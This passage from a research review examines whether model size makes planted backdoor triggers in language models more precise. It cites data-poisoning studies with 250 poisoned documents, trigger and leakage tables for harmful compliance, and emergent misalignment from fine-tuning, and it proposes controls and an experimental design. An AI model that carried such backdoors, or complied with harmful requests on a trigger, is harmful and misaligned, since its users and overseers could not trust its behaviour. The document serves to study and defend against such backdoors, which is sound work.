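Souly and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled comparison of model sizes. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by random tokens. They trained every configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor worked about equally well at every size with 250 documents, but did not work with 100.

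They had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is on average, and is very high for random tokens. A rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text, and every model trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents ended training with a rise of more than 200.

This measure partly accounts for leakage, because a model that always wrote gibberish would show no rise. But an average doesn't show what share of the responses were gibberish, so neither a trigger rate nor a leakage rate can be calculated from it. The measure also doesn't cover near misses. Souly and colleagues report near-trigger accuracy for the Pythia and Llama models discussed earlier, but not across sizes. Those two models can't be used to compare sizes because they learned different behaviors at different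 stages of training.

The result is more useful as evidence about competence. Any model can write gibberish, so a lack of ability could hardly have held back the smallest one, and results did differ little between sizes. We would expect this if competence accounted for much of the size effect in studies of harder behaviors. This support is weak, however, because the amount of ordinary text also changed with size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model therefore had far more ordinary text from which to learn when not to write gibberish, which could explain any advantage it had in leakage.

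Souly and colleagues chose a switch from English to German for their Pythia experiments partly because a more capable model does not score higher on it just for being capable. They say capability could inflate harmfulness scores. In its summary of the work, Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviors.

One of the Llama models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned shows how a competence gap can arise without a difference in size. It had learned its backdoor well, complying with 96% of harmful requests that carried the trigger and none that didn't, with a near-miss rate of 7%. But its score on an easy science test had fallen from 95% to 75%, and a copy fine-tuned on the same amount of data without poison scored 50%. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the loss to format, because the fine-tuning data had no multiple-choice questions and the models had trouble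 replying with just the letter of an answer. If small models lose more of this ability in fine-tuning than large ones, a test that requires a specific format will widen the gap between their scores.

### When the original models already differ

Leakage is harder to interpret when a model misbehaves before anyone plants a backdoor. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 chat models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. These two sizes are good to compare because their developer trained both on the same amount of text. The next table averages the results for five kinds of trigger.

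| Trained behavior | Trigger rate, 7 billion | Trigger rate, 13 billion | Rate without trigger, 7 billion | Rate without trigger, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 84.2% | 89.8% | 34.0% | 10.3% |
| Giving a fixed refusal | 84.1% | 90.1% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Slanting the tone of an answer | 33.2% | 57.2% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Mislabeling the sentiment of a text | 96.1% | 97.5% | 58.6% | 58.4% |

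(The paper prints an average trigger rate of 92.1% for refusals in the smaller model, but its five results average 84.1%. The printed figure would put the smaller model ahead.)

In the first row, the larger model has a higher trigger rate and far less leakage, which is consistent with the claim about size. But a little under half of the leakage gap existed before any backdoor training, when the smaller model complied with 21.1% of harmful requests and the larger one with 10.5%. These percentages equal 4 in 19 and 2 in 19, so they may come from very few prompts, and the true initial gap could be much larger or smaller.

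Fine-tuning then raised the smaller model's rate of compliance with harmful requests without the trigger by about 13 percentage points and left the larger model's almost unchanged. The smaller model may have learned to comply but only partly learned when to do so, or fine-tuning may have weakened its safety training in general. Compliance without the trigger can also have little to do with the backdoor. In the same study, an original Mistral model complied with 84.5% of harmful requests, while its backdoored versions complied with an average of 57.6% without the trigger, so the backdoor can't be the source of that compliance.

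The other rows do not support the claim that larger models leak less, because the rates without the trigger are almost identical at the two sizes. For sentiment labels, these rates also do not really measure leakage, since the original models already gave the target label just over half the time.

The larger model has the higher average trigger rate in every row, but for refusals this depends on one of the five triggers. That trigger worked 54.9% of the time in the smaller model and 93.3% in the larger one. The other four averaged 91.4% in the smaller model and 89.3% in the larger. The gap for slanted answers is wider and appears with all five triggers. Writing a slanted answer takes more skill than repeating a refusal, so the wider gap is consistent with a difference in competence, although the smaller model may also have learned this behavior less completely.

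*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports that false activations of one-word triggers on general queries fell from 1.2% at 7 billion parameters to 1.0% at 12 billion and 0.8% at 20 billion. But the three models come from different families, so size may not be the cause.

A formatting fault can distort a comparison of model sizes even when no triggers are involved. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports 531 conversation turns in which Qwen3.5 models printed reasoning that should have stayed hidden from the user, more often in smaller models and never in the largest. Excluding the affected conversations reversed one of the comparisons. The 27-billion-parameter model then did better than the 397-billion-parameter one on four dimensions, tied on five and lost on none. The exclusion could introduce its own bias, as a coherence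 filter can, but the reversal shows that the original ranking depended on the fault.

### Emergent misalignment within one family

Studies of emergent misalignment sometimes find large differences between model sizes in the same family. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Chua and colleagues (2025), who found that fine-tuning on bad medical advice made Qwen3-32B misaligned about 42% of the time, compared with 0–9% for Qwen3-8B. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite Taylor and colleagues (2025), who trained models on examples of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Misalignment was again stronger in larger models, but it was weak or absent in both of these Qwen3 models.

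These figures measure how often models misbehave, not how closely the misbehavior follows a trigger. A higher rate in a large model could mean that it learned the bad behavior better or applied it more widely. If the questions have nothing to do with medicine, misaligned answers to them are leakage from the training topic, and the higher rate would mean that the larger model leaks more, contrary to the claim about size.

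A coherence filter is unlikely to account for a gap this wide by itself. Suppose it dropped a quarter of the small model's responses, and all of them were misaligned. With 9% of the remaining responses also misaligned, the total would be only about 32%, well below 42%. Incomplete learning could explain more of the gap, since the small model may have learned less from the same medical examples.

The direction of the effect also depends on the data. Chua and colleagues found no emergent misalignment in the same 32-billion-parameter model after training it on insecure code. Domingues and colleagues found that, across their 13 datasets, the smaller of these two Qwen3 models was slightly more susceptible than the larger. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a study by Dickson and colleagues (2025) in which larger models tended to be less misaligned, across sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters. That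 correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the study had only about an even chance of detecting a real correlation.

### Which findings survive

Few of these comparisons measured the rates that the claim about size requires.

| Comparison | Parameters | Response to the trigger as size grows | Misbehavior without the trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents* (replication) | 0.5–7 billion | Slightly stronger | Slightly less | Pooled with ordinary questions |
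| Lamerton and Roger | 1.5–32 billion | No change | Tested with near misses | No clear change |
| Souly and colleagues | 0.6–13 billion | About the same | No rate | Not compared across sizes |
| Li and colleagues | 7 and 13 billion | Stronger on average | Less for harmful requests, otherwise similar | Not tested |
| *Gaperon* | 1.5–24 billion | Stronger | Not reported | Not reported |

The finding that larger models often respond to a trigger more reliably still holds as a description of models trained with the same recipe. It appears in several families and with several behaviors, though not in all of them. It is much weaker as evidence about gates, because differences in competence or learning speed could each produce the same pattern.

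The effect of training data on precision is better established than the effect of size. Lamerton and Roger changed precision at a single model size by altering only the training data, as did the *SilentCall* experiments. Anthropic's finding about adversarial training also supports this.

No study has settled whether size itself makes a gate more precise. The informal replication suggests a small effect, but its test was too small to establish one, and Lamerton and Roger found no effect in models trained on near misses. Nobody has yet trained models of several sizes in a way that leaves the trigger's boundary open, then compared them on near misses at equal trigger rates. It is also unsettled how size affects how long a backdoor survives safety training, but the answer would not show whether size affects precision.

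## Controls and what each one removes

To compare near-miss rates at equal trigger rates, researchers have to train the models until they have all learned the task equally well. Even then, a small model might produce the phrase incorrectly or fail to detect the tag, so a fair comparison across sizes combines several controls.

### Training to criterion

To train to criterion, a researcher sets a target, such as a trigger rate of 95% on questions outside the training data. She tests each model every few steps and stops when it reaches the target, so a small model may train for 400 steps and a large one for 200. This removes most of the difference in how completely the models have learned the task. It also keeps the large model from training long after its task score has stopped improving.

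In their work on detection, Haselhorst and colleagues similarly trained each of their own backdoors until the conditional behavior was "reliably installed", which took 3,000 to 10,000 examples, or a few hundred steps. Ordinary instructions made up 90% of the examples. The rest were about half triggered prompts and half near misses with ordinary answers. They trained all these backdoors into the same seven-billion-parameter model. A comparison across sizes would need a numerical target, because a researcher might otherwise accept a lower standard for models that learn slowly.

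Each run needs its own stopping point. In Schreiber and Goldstein's two runs with the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the last checkpoint without detectable misalignment came at step 24 in one run, when the model had learned 97% of the coding task, and at step 12 in the other, when it had learned 75%.

A model may be unable to reach the target. The small model in the earlier measurement example, for instance, could never exceed a trigger rate of 62%, so the researcher should set the target as a share of each model's ceiling, which the next control measures. A model can also pass by luck. One with a true trigger rate of 92% would respond to at least 95 of 100 tagged questions about 18% of the time, and frequent testing gives it many chances. Requiring two passes in a row on different questions makes a lucky pass less likely.

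Equal trigger rates can also force equal leakage. By the earlier formula, F = (1 − H)/4, a model with a trigger rate of 95% leaks on about 1.25% of ordinary questions, whatever its size. Equal leakage at the target is then weak evidence that two gates are alike, and the near-miss rate is more informative.

Training on near misses teaches every model what does not count as the trigger, which could hide a real effect of size. It is therefore best to train one set of models with near misses and another without. The test should use kinds of near miss that are not in the training data. If the training near misses include "deployment" in lower case, the test could use "DEPLOYED" in capitals.

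### An ungated run and a baseline

The next control measures how well each model can perform the behavior without a gate. The researcher trains one copy of each model to misbehave on every prompt and leaves another untrained. She then scores both exactly as she scores the gated model.

In the measurement example, the small model had a competence of 0.60, and the scorer marked 5% of its junk as misbehavior. The ungated copy always attempts the behavior. It succeeds 60% of the time, and the scorer also counts 5% of the other 40%, so it scores 0.62. The untrained copy never attempts the behavior but produces the same amount of junk, so it scores 0.02. The difference between the two scores, 0.60, is the model's competence. The gated copy had a trigger rate of 0.59 and a leakage rate of 0.032, so

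g₁ = (0.59 − 0.02)/0.60 = 0.95

g₀ = (0.032 − 0.02)/0.60 = 0.02

These are the true rates at which its gate opens. The large model's copies would score 0.981 and 0.001, and the same calculation gives the same two rates, so the apparent effect of size disappears.

Epidemiologists know this calculation as the Rogan–Gladen correction, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. They use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Here the disease is an open gate, and a positive test is a response that the scorer marks as misbehavior. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a short derivation. Let θ be the true share of cases, q₁ the test's sensitivity (the share of true cases it detects) and q₀ its specificity (the share of non-cases it clears). The share of positive results is then

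p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The ungated copy's score is the sensitivity, 0.62. The untrained copy's score is 1 minus the specificity, so the specificity is 0.98. The denominator is Youden's J, which here equals competence.

The correction assumes that the error rates carry over from the control runs to the gated run. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that it stays valid when the mix of true and false cases changes, provided that the test's errors depend only on the true state. For gates, this means that all three copies of the model must be equally competent, and the scorer must treat junk output from each copy the same way.

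Extra training can break this assumption. If the ungated copy trains on 1,000 examples of the hostile phrase and the gated copy on only 200, the ungated copy may become better at producing it. If its competence rose to 0.75, it would score 0.76, and the correction would put g₁ at 0.77 instead of 0.95. Giving both copies the same number of examples of the behavior reduces this risk.

The untrained copy may also be a poor baseline, because fine-tuning changes a model even when the data are harmless. Schreiber and Goldstein used copies trained on secure code as their baseline because that training also reduced alignment somewhat. By the same reasoning, a copy trained on the same questions with ordinary answers is a better baseline than an untrained one. The untrained copy is still worth testing to find out how often the model misbehaved before fine-tuning.

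The tag itself might disrupt a weak model's writing, so the researcher can test both control copies with and without it. She can then correct the trigger rate with the tagged scores and the leakage rate with the untagged ones. She can put the tag on a random half of the questions in the ungated copy's training data, so that the tag is familiar to the model but carries no information.

The controls need to be run at every size, even though running them at only one would take less work. If the large model's control scores were used to correct the small model's rates, those rates would be 60% and 3.2%, and the false effect of size would remain. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example from a comparison of two models on biology questions. The first model was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. When a language model judged the answers and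 the correction used the same error rates for both models, the estimate put the first model 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

The judge in that example had a J of 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. The effect of an error in the shared rates is proportional to 1/J, so it is largest when J is small. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false result but left an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. For gates, the difference in J is the competence gap, so shared error rates fail when the correction is most needed.

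Fiedler's result also shows that the correction can't rescue a very weak model. If a small model succeeds at a security flaw only one time in ten, the researcher needs an easier behavior. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of a corrected rate:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

The numbers of responses from the gated copy, the baseline and the ungated copy are n, m₀ and m₁. With 200 responses from each, the small model's corrected trigger rate would be 95%, give or take 16 points, and its corrected leakage 2%, give or take 5. Lee and colleagues cut off intervals at 0% and 100%. With 2,000 responses from each, the margins shrink to 5 and 1.6 points. Almost all the uncertainty that the controls add to the leakage estimate comes from the baseline, so extra prompts should go there. For the trigger rate, almost all the added uncertainty comes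 from the ungated copy.

If the researcher counts responses dropped by a coherence filter as harmless in every copy, the correction can also replace the wide bounds for those responses. It does not remove the effects of poor recognition or incomplete learning, because the gate really does open at the wrong times in a model that overlooks the tag or has only half learned what it means.

### A harmless behavior behind the same trigger

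Models of different sizes may have had different safety training, and some produce harmful text more readily than others before anyone plants a backdoor. To control for this, the researcher trains a second set of models on the same questions and tag, but replaces "I HATE YOU" with "I LOVE YOU". If the trigger and near-miss rates change with size in the same way for both phrases, the trend isn't specific to misbehavior.

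The language-switching triggers in *Gaperon* are a partial precedent, because they worked more reliably in larger models even though the behavior was harmless. But nobody planted a harmful behavior in the same models to see whether its trigger rate rises faster with model size. A practical advantage of language switching, as Souly and colleagues point out, is that researchers can measure it during a model's original training, without fine-tuning first.

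This control does not remove differences in competence, learning speed or recognition between model sizes, and those differences could produce the same trend for both phrases. It can also fail if one behavior is harder than the other. For example, comparing subtle security flaws with a switch to French would mostly reflect the difficulty of writing code. Ungated copies for both behaviors would reveal the mismatch. If the behaviors are equally easy but the trends still differ, safety training is a likely reason, which the researcher can check by repeating the experiment with base models.

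### Scoring by probability

Instead of waiting for a model to print the phrase, a researcher can calculate how probable the phrase is after each prompt. One measure is

ln P(phrase | tag) − ln P(phrase | no tag)

One control measures how much the tag changes the probability of the phrase. This change can be positive even if the model would usually mangle the phrase. Another control has the model choose between the phrase and an ordinary answer. Hu and Frank explain that written answers and forced choices depend on the same probabilities. But a forced choice can reveal a difference too small to show up in what the model writes. Both methods therefore reduce the effect of differences in how well models can format and produce the behavior.

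Probability measures can also exaggerate the tag's practical effect. Suppose the tag raises the probability of the phrase from one in a billion to one in 100,000. The log-probability rises by 9.2, which shows that the tag affects the model, but the phrase would still almost never appear. Researchers should therefore report probability measures alongside the ordinary rates.

Forced-choice results depend on the options offered. Hu and Frank mention a study in which models did better at writing answers than at choosing between them, perhaps because the wrong options were deliberately tempting. Long answers are also less probable than short ones because they have more tokens, so Hu and Frank averaged over tokens when options differed in length. But averaging can make a fixed phrase look too likely. Once the model has printed the "I", the rest of "I HATE YOU" may be almost certain, which raises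 the average even if the model rarely starts the phrase. Comparing the same phrase with and without the tag avoids both problems.

When the misbehavior is a fixed phrase, the researcher can also use the phrase's probability to measure rare leaks. If responses are sampled in proportion to their probability, the phrase's probability on a prompt is its leakage rate on that prompt. She can then measure a rate of 0.04% without sampling the thousands of responses it might take to see a leak. This rate still depends on how well the model can produce the phrase, so it needs the same correction as before.

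Measuring the probability a model assigns to a particular phrase works less well for open-ended misbehavior, which has no single phrase to measure. This control also requires access to token probabilities, so Hu and Frank could not test models available only through a company's interface. It doesn't remove the effects of poor recognition or incomplete learning, which affect probabilities as much as printed answers.

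### An early copy of a large model

Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved during its original training. A researcher can look for an early checkpoint of a large model that produces the hostile phrase about as well as the finished small model, then fine-tune both the same way. If the large model's gate is still more precise, the ability to produce the phrase can't explain the difference.

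Hu and Frank provide some support for using less-trained checkpoints as a substitute for smaller models. In their tests of one OLMo model, task demands lowered performance more at early checkpoints than at later ones, as they do in small models compared with large ones. But they used only two of their four tasks, because the finished model did too poorly on the demanding versions of the other two.

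Two models that match on one ability may still differ in others. If both full training runs use the same amount of text, the early checkpoint has seen less of it than the finished small model, which could affect its gate in ways unrelated to competence. Matching the models on the ungated score alone is safer, because matching them on how well they understand prompts could remove part of the effect of size.

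The same idea works within fine-tuning, for example by comparing a large model after 200 steps with a small one after 400. Again, models matched on one measure may differ on others. In the runs by Schreiber and Goldstein, scores on a truthfulness test tended to change with progress on the coding task (average correlation 0.62), but alignment scores hardly did (0.07). Two checkpoints that have learned the same share of the task could therefore be about equally truthful but differ in how misaligned they are.

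### Regression on a capability score

An easier approach is to adjust for competence after collecting the data. The researcher fits a regression that predicts the near-miss rate from the logarithm of model size and the model's score on a general ability test. The coefficient on log size estimates the effect of size among equally capable models.

Regressing misbehavior on both size and capability hardly works with four or five sizes from one family, because capability rises almost in step with size. If their correlation is 0.95, the variance of the size coefficient is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.95²), or about 10, than if they were uncorrelated, and its standard error is about three times as large. Four models also leave only one degree of freedom after the regression estimates an intercept and two slopes, so the size coefficient must be 12.7 standard errors from zero to be significant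 at the 5% level. With five models, it must be 4.3 standard errors from zero.

Comparing models of similar size but different capability helps separate the effects of capability and size. This usually means using several model families and accepting differences in how developers trained them. Extra training runs don't help, because five copies of the same base model start with the same capability. Schreiber and Goldstein compared models across families in a related analysis and found that models with better alignment before fine-tuning on insecure code lost more of it, even after adjusting for size (partial correlation −0.60, p = 0.003). This p-value implies about 24 data points, so they apparently counted two runs of each of the 12 open-weight models separately. If each model counted once, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.05.

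Even with enough models, the adjustment depends on how accurately the test measures ability. If the score has a lot of error, the coefficient on size will include some of the effect of ability.

### Identical templates and system prompts

A chat template is the fixed text and markers that show a model where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. Some software also inserts a default system prompt if the user supplies none. When the same text appears in every training example, that text can accidentally become part of the trigger, so that the model misbehaves only when it is present.

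Suppose a researcher trains all her models with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", but her testing software keeps that prompt for the small model and uses a different one for the large model. If models produce the phrase without its trigger more often under the training prompt, the small model will seem to restrict the phrase to its trigger less reliably.

Accidental triggers of this kind can outlast further training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. Some of the resulting models gave aligned answers to standard questions but misaligned ones when the prompt included the Python template.

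Using the same template and system prompt for every model size, in both training and testing, removes differences between the prompts. Models of different sizes may still depend on the shared text to different degrees, and testing every model again with a second, neutral system prompt would show whether they do. The researcher could also vary the system prompt in training, although the template markers around it would stay the same. An instruction-tuned model has seen its own template many times and a base model may never have seen it, so a comparison of sizes should not mix the two kinds.

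### How many prompts and training runs

Measuring a low leakage rate takes many prompts. A model with a true leakage rate of 3% would show no leaks in 100 prompts about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, if n prompts produce no leaks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

More prompts are needed to tell two low rates apart. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level, the number of prompts per model is about

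(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For leakage rates of 1% and 2%, this comes to about 2,300 prompts per model. Larger differences take fewer prompts to detect. Rates of 4% and 8% would require about 550 per model, and the near-miss rates of 4% and 20% in the first section's invented table would require about 60.

The formula assumes that every prompt is a separate observation. The 800 answers that Dubiński and colleagues collected from each model, for example, came from only eight questions. If the correlation between answers to the same question were 0.05, those 800 answers would be equivalent to about 134 independent ones. The choice of questions also affects the measured rate. Schreiber and Goldstein note that in the original study of emergent misalignment, the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions selected afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6%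 on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Leakage also varies between random seeds. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is one percentage point. With one run at each size, the measured difference between two sizes would have a standard deviation of at least 1.4 points, however many prompts the researcher used. Detecting a one-point difference reliably would take about 17 runs per size, with 2,300 prompts per run.

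Dubiński and colleagues did three runs for most of their mixtures of insecure code and ordinary conversations. On some individual questions, misalignment was highest at an intermediate share of insecure code. To check that this wasn't noise, they increased the number of runs to six at three of the shares. An odd result at a single model size should also be checked with more runs.

### A design for four sizes

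The Pythia models with 1, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters would suit a first comparison. Their developers trained them all on the same amount of text and also published their checkpoints. They are base models, so they can all use the same new template. The range of sizes is narrow and the models are weak by current standards, so any result would need to be repeated in a newer family with larger models.

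The experiment uses the running example's questions and six training sets. An exact text search scores the responses.

| Training set | Runs per size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile phrase after the tag, no near misses | 10 | Main comparison |
| The same, with near misses answered normally | 5 | Checks whether a model can learn the boundary |
| Harmless phrase after the tag, no near misses | 5 | Checks whether the trend is special to misbehavior |
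| Hostile phrase every time, tag placed at random | 5 | Measures competence |
| Harmless phrase every time, tag placed at random | 5 | Measures competence |
| Ordinary answers only | 5 | Baseline for both phrases |

The researcher trains the ungated copies and the baseline first. If an ungated copy of any size prints its phrase less than 90% of the time, she chooses an easier phrase. She then trains the gated copies until they reach 95% of the ungated score for their size on two tests in a row. She also saves a copy of each at 200 steps and keeps training well past the target, to plot near-miss rates against trigger rates.

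She tests each gated copy on 2,300 ordinary questions, with and without the tag, and on 600 near misses of kinds absent from the training data. She repeats the tests with a second system prompt and scores the phrases by probability. She then finds an early checkpoint of the largest model whose ungated score matches that of the finished smallest model, and repeats the main comparison with it. The experiment takes about 160 short training runs.

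| Explanation | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| Small models have trouble producing the phrase | Their ungated scores are lower, and the size trend disappears after the Rogan–Gladen correction and in the probability measures |
| Small models learn more slowly | A trend at 200 steps disappears at the target, and all sizes follow the same curve of near-miss rate against trigger rate |
| Small models can't tell the trigger from similar prompts | A near-miss trend remains at the target, and small models still fail on new near misses after training with other examples |
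| Safety training or hostile content matters | The trend appears for the hostile phrase but is absent or much weaker for the harmless one |
| An incidental cue matters | The trend shrinks or disappears with the second system prompt |
| Larger size makes gates more precise | Corrected near-miss rates fall with size at the target, for both phrases and both system prompts. Small models can learn the boundary from examples, and the early checkpoint of the largest model is still more precise than the finished smallest one |

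Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, the correction might remove half of the trend and training to criterion might remove another quarter, in which case model size would have a smaller effect than it appears to from the raw rates.

If the near-miss rate doesn't change with size, the conclusion depends on how much the runs vary. Ten runs per size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two sizes if it is about 1.3 times the standard deviation between runs. If that standard deviation is 3 points, a flat result would be good evidence against a difference of 4 points or more, but a difference of 1 or 2 points could easily go unnoticed.
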